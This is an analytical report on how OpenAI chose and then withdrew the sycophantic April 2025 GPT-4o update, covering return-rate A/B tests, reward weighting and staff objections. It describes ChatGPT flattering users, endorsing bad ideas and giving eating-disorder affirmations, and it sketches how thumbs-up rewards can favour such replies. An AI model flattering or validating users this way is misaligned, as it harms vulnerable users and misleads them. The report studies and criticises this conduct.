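# Reporting on how OpenAI used return rates to choose ChatGPT versions

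## How ChatGPT updates were built, tested and released in early 2025

ChatGPT is a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025) reported that OpenAI had tested several versions of a spring update on users. According to four employees cited in the article, users were more likely to return daily to one of the versions. The article also reported that OpenAI released that version even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said it felt off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too much.

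The update was to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default language model (the program that writes the replies). OpenAI introduced it in May 2024 and kept changing it under the same name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list new versions in August, September and November 2024 and in January, March and April 2025. The January version used more emoji and early testers of the March version noticed fewer, so two people who used GPT-4o a few weeks apart could have got replies in rather different styles. Willison (2025), an independent software developer, wrote that outside programmers used the name chatgpt-4o-latest for whichever version was then in ChatGPT. According to the Times, OpenAI internally called the late March version GG and the April version HH.

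OpenAI's public notes on these changes gave little detail. In August 2024 it wrote that experiments and qualitative feedback had shown that users "tend to prefer" the new version, and admitted that it did not yet have a good way to describe how the responses differed. OpenAI was already citing users' preferences in experiments as a reason for an update eight months before HH.

### From training change to release

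The fullest public account of the process is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on 2 May, a week after the failed release. In it OpenAI explains its own mistake, and outsiders cannot check most of the account. But the most useful parts are OpenAI's admissions about what its tests could not catch or stop, and it had little to gain by inventing those.

An update began with a base model that had already learned from a large amount of text. OpenAI then gave it new post-training, the stage that turns a general model into an assistant with a particular manner. The model first learned to imitate ideal responses from humans or existing models. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote responses to a prompt, OpenAI's system scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI used several of these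 scores, called reward signals, at once. They covered correctness, helpfulness, safety, how much users liked the responses, and agreement with its Model Spec (the company's written description of how its models should behave). The weight OpenAI gave each signal shaped the assistant's manner.

Engineers often tested many small training changes independently and then combined them into a single candidate version. The changes in the April update included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI said each had looked beneficial individually, but its early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, defined sycophancy as being overly flattering or agreeable. The May post widened the definition to include validating a user's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

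One of the April changes was an additional reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's responses. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never trained on this data before, since it had been collecting it for a couple of years. He may have read too much into the word "additional", because OpenAI's first explanation described thumbs feedback as a normal part of training and blamed too much attention to short-term reactions.

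Once OpenAI had a candidate model, it ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions and involve no live users. The questions covered areas such as maths, coding, chat performance and personality. OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be.

Experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well also talked to each candidate, which OpenAI informally called a vibe check. They were there to catch what automated evaluations and user experiments might miss. OpenAI acknowledged that this involved judgment and taste.

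Safety evaluations had more formal standing, and some could block a release. Those mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone seeking dangerous help. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, including questions about suicide and health. It used its tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception more to track overall progress than to block a launch. Frontier models also went through checks on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and through red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

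The last step in OpenAI's list was a small A/B test, in which a company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Because the groups are random, a difference between large groups probably comes from the version rather than the people in them. OpenAI said it looked at thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and "usage patterns". A return rate would fit under "usage patterns", but the post did not mention one.

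The Times account differs from OpenAI's in two ways. OpenAI described reviewing "a model candidate", one at a time, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries described many candidates, which the company narrowed to a handful by their intelligence and safety scores before one stood out in the A/B test. The idea that return rates helped to choose among versions therefore rests on the newspaper's sources. The reporters also placed the vibe check after the A/B test, whereas OpenAI listed it before. OpenAI's list gives categories and may not be in strict order, so both accounts could be right. If the newspaper's order is correct, the staff who doubted HH were objecting to a version that had already done well in the A/B test.

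OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as able to block a release. The vibe check informed the decision but carried no veto. OpenAI mentioned no pass mark for the A/B test, whose results managers weighed. The deployment process missed sycophancy because it included no test for it, although OpenAI had research on related problems. After the rollback, the company promised to treat personality and other behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good.

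### What a return rate measures

A return rate, also called retention, is the share of users in one period who are active again in the next:

$$\text{return rate} = \frac{\text{users active in the first period who are active again in the next}}{\text{users active in the first period}}$$

With invented numbers, a comparison of two versions would go like this:

- Version A: 10,000 people use it on Monday and 6,000 of them come back on Tuesday, a return rate of 60%.
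- Version B: 10,000 other people use it on Monday and 6,200 of them come back on Tuesday, a return rate of 62%.
- Version B leads by 2 percentage points, or 200 people in every 10,000.

OpenAI has not published the formula it used, but it disclosed in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) that it ran experiments on the platform of a company called Statsig. Statsig's *User Accounting Metrics (DAU/WAU/etc.)* lists the daily version of this same fraction under the name "stickiness". The weekly version is the share of users active 8 to 14 days ago who were also active in the last seven days. Statsig has separate measures for new users only. It also warns that using stickiness as a day-by-day experiment metric makes false alarms and missed effects more likely, because each day's value is closely tied to the next. That is a reason not to assume that OpenAI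 used the standard measure unchanged.

The choice of period can change the winner. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, compared chatbots on the app of Chai Research, a company whose users chat with fictional characters. They assigned new users at random to groups, kept each group on one chatbot, and defined retention on day $k$ as

$$R(k) = \frac{S(k)}{|G|}$$

where $|G|$ is the size of the group and $S(k)$ the number of its members who used the chatbot on day $k$. One model, Vicuna, lost users more slowly than a blend of three models but started from much lower retention, so it would have needed a long test to catch up. A next-day comparison and a comparison after several months might have favoured different chatbots.

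Return rates differ from time spent, though people easily confuse the two. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question every morning has a perfect daily return rate but spends almost no time there, while someone else might talk to it for six hours on a Sunday and then stay away for a month. Lu and colleagues therefore distinguished between the two measures, and regarded time spent as closer to what they wanted from an entertainment app.

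The number of daily active users covers the whole product and can rise because of advertising, a new feature or a news story. A higher number after an update therefore doesn't show that the new version brings people back more often than the old one would have. Showing that requires comparing groups that used different versions over the same days.

Thumbs ratings apply to single responses, and only some users give them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart, a similar kind of rating, to about 0.1% of messages. When the researchers trained a model to earn more hearts, the version trained most strongly toward that goal received 28% more. The share of its responses containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, since people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. Saying goodbye can earn hearts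 whether or not the user ever returns. A side-by-side preference is narrower still, because the user chooses on the spot between two responses to the same prompt. OpenAI could have found that users preferred a version's responses without learning whether they would return the next day, which is why the Times reported the two results for HH separately.

### Three uses of a return rate

A company can make it a goal to raise its return rate. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. A company can pursue such a goal without changing the model, for instance by improving its phone app.

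The return rate can also serve as a selection metric, used to choose among versions that have already been trained. Training has set each version's manner by then, and the company compares how often people come back to each one. According to the Times, OpenAI used it this way in April 2025.

Return visits can also be a reward signal, used in training to change the model itself. Neither OpenAI's explanations nor the Times article described them being used this way. Both traced the trouble with HH to signals of what users liked, which OpenAI identified as thumbs data. OpenAI's list of what its reward signals cover didn't mention return visits, but the list ended in "and so on", so the omission is only weak evidence that they weren't used. Training on return visits is difficult because a person may read thirty responses on Monday and come back on Tuesday, and it's hard to tell which of the thirty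 brought them back. Han and colleagues named next-day return as a possible signal but cautioned that retention is much harder to model than a rating on a particular response, and they left training on it to future work.

A Chai Research project aimed to increase retention and used it as the final test, but chose the chatbot's responses using a different measure. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a scoring model built from signs of interest within conversations, such as whether the user kept talking or asked for a different response. The chatbot drafted several responses and sent the one with the highest score. The scores were similar to a reward signal, but not one in the strict sense, because they filtered drafts and did not retrain the chatbot. The researchers measured retention separately by following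 two groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days, and reported a gain of more than 30%. They called retention a "challenging and expensive" metric because the same people have to stay on the same chatbot for the whole period.

Evidence for one use is therefore weak evidence for the others. A memo that sets a target for return visits does not show that anyone used them to choose a model. A version that wins on return rate in an A/B test may not have been trained to bring people back, since training on thumbs ratings could have had that effect by accident. And when a test's results include return rate, the decision may have been based on that or on other metrics.

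The uses can still influence one another. Han and colleagues chose hearts as their reward signal partly because hearts correlated with retention: a 10-point rise in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. Return visits therefore influenced training indirectly, though they were never the reward. Repeatedly choosing versions by return rate could have a similar effect if each winner's training recipe carried over into the next update. An account of a single A/B test is not enough to establish whether OpenAI did either.

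### March to November 2025

- 27 March: OpenAI releases the GPT-4o update that matches the Times's description of GG.
- 24–25 April: It rolls out HH, starting on Thursday and finishing on Friday.
- 27 April: On Sunday the company decides to withdraw HH. Late that night it edits the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, to dampen the flattery.
- 28–29 April: OpenAI returns ChatGPT to the earlier version, which takes about 24 hours.
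- 2 May: It publishes its longer explanation of the release process.
- 4 August: It writes publicly that it pays attention to return visits.
- August: GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default model. GPT-4o stays available to some users until OpenAI retires it from ChatGPT in February 2026.
- 2 September: OpenAI announces that it is buying Statsig.
- October: Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declares a "Code Orange" over competition. According to the Times, his message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.
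- Late November: The New York Times publishes its investigation. A reprint, The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), carries the date 25 November.

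## What employees told the New York Times about the April 2025 version

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives, safety engineers and researchers. Some spoke with the company's approval and had been working to make ChatGPT safer. Others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Both kinds of account could be biased, because an employee cleared to talk will probably avoid embarrassing the company, and one who talks in secret may have a grievance.

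The figure of 40 is for the whole article, which also covers users' mental health crises, OpenAI's early dealings with a companion app and the model it released in August. The passage about HH has far fewer stated sources. Four employees described HH's result in the A/B test, three described an internal discussion of flattery, and one gave the view of the team that checked HH's tone. These groups may overlap, so the passage has between four and eight stated sources.

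The newspaper is also suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. Katz (2026), in *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'*, reported on a newly unsealed memorandum in which the publishers quote internal messages by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Turley is also the main named source for the newspaper's account of how OpenAI began measuring use. The lawsuit gives the Times an interest in unflattering facts about OpenAI. But the suit concerns the use of journalism, and OpenAI had already admitted six months earlier that it released the update over some testers' doubts. The claim about return rates depends most on trusting the reporters, because OpenAI's post-mortem did not mention them.

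### Turley's account of measuring use

Turley joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after working at the file-storage company Dropbox and the grocery-delivery company Instacart. He helped release ChatGPT a few months later. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which tracked, among other things, how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month.

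"This was controversial at the time," Turley said. Until then, staff had cared whether a demonstration of new research, such as the image generator DALL-E, impressed people. He recalled colleagues asking why it would "matter if people use the thing or not".

The article doesn't include those colleagues' own accounts, and Turley was describing an argument his side had won. Still, he spoke on the record and had no obvious reason to invent it. He remembered them objecting that usage was irrelevant to a research laboratory. This is a different concern from whether chasing usage might harm people, so his story isn't evidence that staff had warned about return rates since 2023.

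Turley did not say that OpenAI was comparing versions of the model in 2023. The article moves from those early counts to HH with a single sentence, which states that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become "an important measuring stick". The reporters named no source for this. The sentence comes right after Turley's interview, so he may be the source, but the reporters could also have been summarizing what several people told them. The phrase could mean that the return rate was a company goal, a way of choosing versions, or both.

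The reporters didn't name the measurement company either, but they wrote that OpenAI has since acquired it. Statsig, the experiment platform that OpenAI bought in 2025, may be that company, but this is a guess. The Decoder's *OpenAI buys analytics startup Statsig* describes its business as A/B testing and feature management, which most people wouldn't call audience measurement. If the guess is right, OpenAI already had a supplier in 2023 that could report return visits separately for each version.

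Turley was more emphatic in March 2026 on BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), an episode of an investors' podcast. He was asked to divide 100 points among all possible metrics and gave them all to long-term retention, according to Stellar Moments' summary of the interview. This fits what the Times reported about his priorities, although he was speaking almost a year after HH and about a longer period than a day. According to the podcast's notes, people who give up on ChatGPT often return months later. A test that looked only at daily return would count them as lost.

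### HH in the A/B test

Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, using slightly different training recipes. They aimed to improve the model's science, coding and what Hill and Valentino-DeVries called "fuzzier traits, like intuition". One version, HH, stood out among the handful that reached the A/B test.

In this account, OpenAI considered return rates after dropping the versions that did badly on the intelligence and safety tests, so the rates could only help it choose among finalists that had all passed. That is a smaller role than "OpenAI chose its model by return rate" would suggest, though it could still be decisive if the finalists' other scores were close. The reporters did not attribute the narrowing of the field or the word "standout" to anyone.

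Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Their account is the main evidence that OpenAI looked at return rates when it compared versions.

The Times attributed the A/B test result only to "four employees at the company". It gave no job titles and didn't say whether any of them had worked on the test or seen its figures, so they could have run the experiment or just heard about it from a colleague. It was more specific about a staff announcement that Turley made in October, which it attributed to four employees "with access to OpenAI's Slack", the company's internal messaging system. Four people are unlikely to have invented the same result, but they could all have picked up the same mistake if they learned of it from one presentation. A favourable return-rate result therefore quite likely circulated inside OpenAI,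 but it is less certain that the article describes it exactly.

Even with more sources, it would be hard to tell how much return rates influenced OpenAI's choice of HH, because users both preferred its responses and came back more often. If another version had won on return rate while HH won on preference, OpenAI's choice would have shown which measure it trusted more. As it is, the company might have picked HH even if it had never looked at return rates.

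The reporters also claimed, more broadly, that a series of updates in 2025 increased usage of ChatGPT, which they described as OpenAI turning a dial. They gave no source or figure for this. HH was available for less than a week, so it can hardly explain much of a rise over several months. The claim must be mostly about other updates, for which the article contains no A/B results.

### What Model Behavior objected to

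Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, carried out the vibe check on HH. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off. The reporters then wrote that HH did too much to prolong conversations and was excessive in its praise and agreement. They didn't attribute this separately, but it seems to come from the same person.

Over the years, the team had helped turn ChatGPT from what the Times called a "prudent robot" into a warm and empathetic friend. If the staff who had made it warmer thought that HH went too far, their opinion deserves more weight than a general dislike of chatty software would.

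The testers complained about over-the-top validation and eagerness to keep the conversation going. Only the first is sycophancy in the usual sense, and OpenAI may have been advertising the second. In its release notes for 25 April, OpenAI described the new version as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes", which testers could easily have experienced as pushiness. A chatbot that keeps suggesting another step will probably increase the time users spend per visit, but the article includes no evidence on whether it also brings them back the next day.

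Three employees said that Model Behavior set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. The reporters gave no date for the channel, but they mention it before they describe the release, which suggests that the team was already calling the problem sycophancy before HH was released to everyone. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. The two accounts could both be true if the team discussed sycophancy internally but passed on a vaguer concern.

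One person's account is weak evidence of what a whole team thought. The article does not say whether the members agreed or whether anyone asked for a delay. Saying that the model felt off may have meant that it should not be released, or only that the next version should be toned down. There was clearly some objection, because OpenAI's May post also said that some expert testers had found the model slightly off.

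Researchers had known about the danger of sycophancy for years. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mentioned, but did not name, a researcher who identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, names Ajeya Cotra, who that year distinguished "saints", which perform as intended, from "sycophants", which tell users what they want to hear, and "schemers", which only pretend to help. It also describes a 2022 study in which Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found that training on people's ratings of responses did not remove sycophancy and might encourage a model to keep it. According to the Times, Anthropic had a test for sycophancy that year, and OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy among the behaviours ChatGPT should avoid.

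OpenAI was still working on such a test when HH came up for release. Some AI experts were astounded that it didn't already have one. Without the test, the Model Behavior team had only its own impression of HH to weigh against the experiment's results.

The article also includes a warning about return visits that relates to an earlier dispute. "Training chatbots to engage with people and keep them coming back presented risks," said Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI. She added that some of the harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The passage concerns an argument that began in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology and let people create chatbot friends. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research, recalled that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their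 companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Krueger thought that supplying Replika was risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger's remark is good evidence that people inside OpenAI had linked repeat use to harm early on, but it doesn't show how the company ran its tests in April 2025.

### The decision to release it

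Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote, "But when decision time came, performance metrics won out over vibes." They did not attribute this statement to anyone or name a meeting, document or person behind the decision.

OpenAI released HH on Friday 25 April despite the team's reservations, and later wrote that positive signals from users who had tried it had decided the matter. The phrase "performance metrics" could cover everything OpenAI had measured, including the intelligence and safety scores, or only the A/B results, which included both preference and return rate. On either reading, the sentence means that OpenAI gave measurements more weight than impressions, but it doesn't identify return rate as the deciding measurement.

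Turley was overseeing the update and may well have made the decision, but someone else may have given final approval. The Times interviewed him and quoted him on the early history of metrics and the scramble after the update, but not on the decision.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints began right away. ChatGPT told a user who jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea "has potential". DeepLearning.AI reported that when another user claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster from a runaway trolley, ChatGPT replied that this wasn't wrong. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry, and ChatGPT supplied them, according to Bloomberg.

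The reporters contrasted the A/B testers, who had liked HH, with OpenAI's "most vocal users", who hated it. The two reactions are compatible, because people who post screenshots on social media are not a random sample, and a version can please most users slightly while appalling a few. People may also have enjoyed the flattery at first and then tired of it. OpenAI hinted at this in its first explanation, quoted by eWeek, which said the company had not fully accounted for "how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". The backlash does not show that the A/B result was wrong. Users may have kept returning to HH at the higher rate until OpenAI withdrew it, but the company has published no figures that would show whether they did.

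### The withdrawal, and which version came back

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. The next day the ChatGPT teams gathered in a war room at the company's San Francisco headquarters. "We need to solve it frickin' quickly," Turley recalled thinking. The teams concluded that HH flattered people because its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The A/B results help explain why OpenAI's testing did not stop its release.

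Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI went back to GG, the version from late March, but DeepLearning.AI wrote that the company reverted to gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which would be the version from November 2024. OpenAI did not name the version. It first described it as "an earlier version with more balanced behavior" and, in its longer post, as "the previous GPT‑4o version".

The evidence suggests that the "previous" version was the one from late March. Between the November version and HH, OpenAI's release notes list two new versions of GPT-4o, on 29 January and 27 March, and none between 27 March and 25 April. Going back to the November version would have undone both updates, and the Times reported that OpenAI chose GG because it did not want to lose the March gains in maths, science and coding.

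The November date may come from how OpenAI names the models it sells to outside programmers, some of which have a date in their name. When the March version came out, OpenAI offered it to programmers only under the undated name chatgpt-4o-latest and promised a dated version later. Someone looking for the last dated GPT-4o before HH could have picked the November one. This explanation is a guess, but the conclusion that the date is a mistake doesn't depend on it.

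It matters that OpenAI restored GG, because GG was probably sycophantic too, though less so than HH. Fortune quoted Altman admitting on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". The last two updates at that point were GG, the March version, and HH. Two other pieces of evidence, both weak, point the same way. CTV News mentioned a user who complained in late March that ChatGPT had gone from neutral and cold to talking "like a youth pastor trying to act cool with the kids". eWeek traced the whole problem to the 27 March update, though that update can't fully explain it, since OpenAI withdrew the April one.

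The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. It described ChatGPT acting as an echo chamber for some people throughout the spring and summer. HH was not in use for nearly all of that time, so most of the crises must have involved other versions, chiefly GG, though a reader could come away thinking that OpenAI ignored Model Behavior over HH and that these crises followed. No one in the article described how GG had done on return rates or whether any staff had objected to it.

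### The dispute over break reminders

OpenAI staff also disagreed about whether ChatGPT should encourage heavy users to take a break. The syndicated copy in the Khaleej Times omits the passage on this, but an extract on the MIT Media Lab's website includes it. The Media Lab had worked with OpenAI's safety researchers to study how ChatGPT affects people's emotional lives. In March 2025, a month before HH, they reported that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

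The safety researchers told the reporters that one idea from the study was to nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team for it. According to three employees, some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The suggestion "fell by the wayside" for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. ChatGPT now encourages breaks during long sessions.

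The criticism of the study is only partly fair. OpenAI described the Media Lab's part as a randomised controlled trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT over four weeks. An ethics board approved it, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. OpenAI's own part combined surveys with an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions. By the standards of the subject, this was reasonably large and careful work. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to heavy or light use, so the trial could not show whether heavy use made people worse off or whether people who were already struggling used ChatGPT more. The critics may have had this in mind, but the reporters don't say.

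The testimony describes researchers who hesitated and colleagues who doubted the evidence, but no one in the passage says that the team was protecting its return rate or any other metric. A break reminder can also shorten a visit without lowering the daily return rate, because someone who takes a break on Monday night can still come back on Tuesday. The episode shows that by the spring of 2025, before OpenAI counted more frequent visits in favour of HH, it had its own evidence that more use was not always good for the user.

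### Claims and sources

| Claim | Type of source | Number of sources |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI began tracking hourly to monthly use in early 2023 | Named executive (Turley) | 1 |
| Some colleagues doubted that usage mattered | Named executive (Turley) | 1 |
| Return rates were an important yardstick by April 2025 | None stated | – |
| OpenAI cut many candidates to a handful on intelligence and safety scores | None stated | – |
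| Users preferred HH and were likelier to return to it daily | Unnamed employees | 4 |
| Model Behavior said that HH felt off | Unnamed member of the team | 1 |
| Model Behavior set up a Slack channel on sycophancy | Unnamed employees | 3 |
| Performance metrics won out over the vibe check | None stated | – |
| OpenAI went back to GG | None stated | – |
| Training had overweighted exchanges that users liked | None stated | – |
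| Safety researchers suggested break reminders | Safety researchers | Not given |
| Some staff thought the study of heavy users too small and poorly designed | Unnamed employees | 3 |
| OpenAI left the break suggestion aside for months | None stated | – |

The reporters may still have had sources for the claims marked "None stated." Newspapers often leave out the attribution when several people agree or when a document confirms the point, and with more than 40 interviews either is plausible here. But without attribution, readers can't judge how good the sources were. Some of the unattributed claims have support elsewhere. For example, OpenAI had publicly described the overweighting of what users liked. The claim about the yardstick has only general support, from OpenAI's statements that it pays attention to whether people return.

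### What the article leaves out

Several facts would help to show how much return rates counted in the choice of HH, and the article includes none of them:

- **The size of the difference.** "More likely to come back" could mean two extra people in a hundred or two in ten thousand. With hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI could run a test large enough to detect either.
- **The sample.** OpenAI has said only that its A/B tests involve a small number of users. The reporters didn't say how many people tried HH, or whether they were new or regular users, free or paying.
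- **The duration.** A test of a few days might capture the novelty of a new personality. A longer one would have a better chance of catching people who grew tired of it.
- **The comparison.** HH stood out among the finalists, but the article doesn't make clear whether users returned to it more often than to the other finalists, to GG, or to both. If the comparison was with GG, HH beat a version that was already flattering people.
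- **The weight given to return rates.** OpenAI may have had a formula for combining them with preferences and test scores, or managers may have looked at a page of results and formed a view. Return rates could have been the main argument for HH or a pleasant extra.
- **Earlier updates.** The reporters described the use of return rates for this one update. If OpenAI had picked GG or previous versions in the same way, the habit would matter more than any single test.
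- **Who decided.** Without a name it's impossible to say whether the person who approved HH had read Model Behavior's objections, had seen the return figures, or knew about both.

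## What OpenAI has said about return visits and staff objections

When OpenAI publicly explained HH, it neither confirmed nor denied comparing return rates. It was more open about its testers' doubts. In later statements on other subjects, it said that it tracks whether people come back.

### The explanations of April and May 2025

OpenAI published its first explanation on 29 April, as it was finishing the rollback, without mentioning the A/B test or the staff who had doubted the model before its release. Three days later it disclosed those doubts and said it had considered whether to hold the update back because of them.

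According to this second post, the offline evaluations and A/B results supported release, and the only evidence against it was "the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI called its decision to go ahead "the wrong call" and conceded that the testers had noticed something its measurements had missed.

OpenAI attributed that decision to the response of users who had tried the model, which is more specific than the Times's phrase "performance metrics". But it was vague about what that response was, and gave no results for ratings, side-by-side choices or usage patterns. The post neither supports nor contradicts the employees' claim that people also came back more often. OpenAI may have left out return rates because they had counted for little, or because it felt that an apology for a flattering chatbot was an awkward place to mention a commercial measure.

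OpenAI did criticize its A/B tests for lacking the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. If the employees are right, the tests had another defect, because they measured return visits, which favoured a model that flattered people. A sycophancy test supplies the missing signal, but managers still have to decide what to do with a version that does badly on sycophancy and well on return visits.

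OpenAI also wrote in the post that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected a fairly subtle change. Yet it had published a release note on 25 April, and Altman had promoted the update on X. Perhaps OpenAI meant that it gave no advance notice. Even so, it's odd that the company expected a subtle change when its own testers were worried about the model's tone and style.

### How the training went wrong

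OpenAI said its primary reward signal, which it didn't describe further, had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that the April changes together weakened that signal's influence. It thought that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which can favour agreeable responses, had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

A weighted sum shows how this can happen. OpenAI has not published its formula, and the numbers here are invented:

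$$r = w_{\text{main}}\, r_{\text{main}} + w_{\text{thumbs}}\, r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

Here $r$ is the total reward for a reply, each $w$ is the weight of a signal, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the model writes a frank reply and a flattering one to the same prompt.

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with 10% weight on thumbs | Total with 50% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
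| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The winner changes between the last two columns, even though the replies stay the same. With these numbers, the flattering reply wins once thumbs ratings carry more than a third of the weight, and above that threshold training makes flattering replies more likely.

The same arithmetic could explain why each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. If two changes each moved 20% of the weight from the main signal to one that rewards approval, either change alone would leave the frank reply ahead. Together they would move 40%, and the flattering reply would win. OpenAI didn't say whether its changes added up in this way.

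OpenAI was less sure about memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations. It had seen the feature make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

If HH did bring people back more often, by OpenAI's account that was a side effect of training for other things. Flattery may have been the reason, or better memory, since people may have more reason to return to a chatbot that remembers what they are working on.

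### Did anyone flag sycophancy?

OpenAI said it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but that no one had explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing, where some experts were more concerned about tone and style. The Slack channel that employees described to Hill and Valentino-DeVries does not necessarily contradict this, because it could have been one of those discussions.

There are several ways in which both accounts could be true:

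- **The warning stayed informal.** The team may have talked about sycophancy in the channel, while the comments that reached the people deciding on the release said only that HH felt off.
- **The two sides used different words for the same complaint.** A chatbot that praises people extravagantly has a problem with its tone, and someone summarizing the testers' comments could have put it under that heading.
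- **Different people were involved.** OpenAI was describing the concerns of "some" expert testers, who may not have been the people using the channel.
- **The channel came later.** This is possible, but once HH was out, sycophancy was a public joke, and a channel opened then would hardly have been worth reporting.

The informal warning seems the most likely explanation, perhaps combined with a difference in wording. According to OpenAI, the people who did the vibe checks had internalized the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. They probably thought of the word "sycophancy" when they complained of over-the-top validation, but it probably never got into whatever they submitted, particularly as OpenAI had no sycophancy test whose result they would have had to report. If so, OpenAI's sentence is accurate about the testing but understates what its staff knew.

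OpenAI's internal records could settle most of this. The channel's creation date and messages would show whether the team was discussing HH there before the rollout began on 24 April. The testers' written comments would show whether they used the word "sycophancy" or an obvious equivalent. If any comment called HH sycophantic, OpenAI's statement would be false. Notes from the release decision would show how much of the messages and comments the decision-makers saw. If the channel was full of warnings about HH but the written comments mentioned only tone, both accounts would be true, and the team's warnings would not have reached management.

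The mistake was more serious if managers knew that their own specialists considered the model sycophantic and released it because users liked it. They would then have accepted a risk that, under OpenAI's own rules, they should have avoided. Overruling a vague unease because test results were good, by contrast, is an error that many companies might make.

### The changes OpenAI promised

OpenAI ended the May post with a list of changes to its release process. Its later publications give some evidence about which changes it made.

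| Promise in May 2025 | Later public evidence |
|---|---|
| Treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good | The release notes to August 2026 record no launch that OpenAI blocked for this reason |
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | In March 2026 OpenAI listed sycophancy among the things it tests for |
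| Give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions | No published account of a later decision in the release notes |
| Let volunteers try some updates first, in an "alpha" phase | No mention in the release notes |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B experiments | New evaluations, but no details of what the A/B tests now measure |
| Test better whether models follow the Model Spec | A public set of test prompts |
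| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Announcements continue, but several list no limitations |

The promise about blocking launches matters most for return rates. It leaves them and the other measurements in the A/B test but commits OpenAI to letting a serious objection override them, on qualitative evidence if necessary. Under that rule, Model Behavior's doubts could have stopped HH. But OpenAI did not say who would decide when an objection is serious enough, or whether the testers could insist.

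Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI has kept this promise, because a company has little reason to announce a version it never released. The nearest case in OpenAI's release notes is from June 2025, when it withdrew a new version of a smaller model, o4-mini, that was meant to improve the length of responses. OpenAI withdrew it within a week, after automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. As with HH, OpenAI acted quickly, but only after the release.

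OpenAI wrote on its alignment blog that its Model Spec tests consist of 596 prompts on 225 specific points, covering every policy section of the document. Each prompt comes with a short description of a compliant answer. Tests like these can catch a model that flatters people in violation of the Model Spec, but they don't show how OpenAI weighs the results against what users do.

OpenAI's record on explaining limitations is the easiest to check. In its June 2025 note on an update to ChatGPT's voice mode, OpenAI warned that audio quality could drop occasionally and that users might hear unintended sounds resembling adverts or background music. It listed no known limitations in its notes on the February, March and May 2026 changes to style and tone, which are the updates most like HH.

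### Return visits as a sign of usefulness

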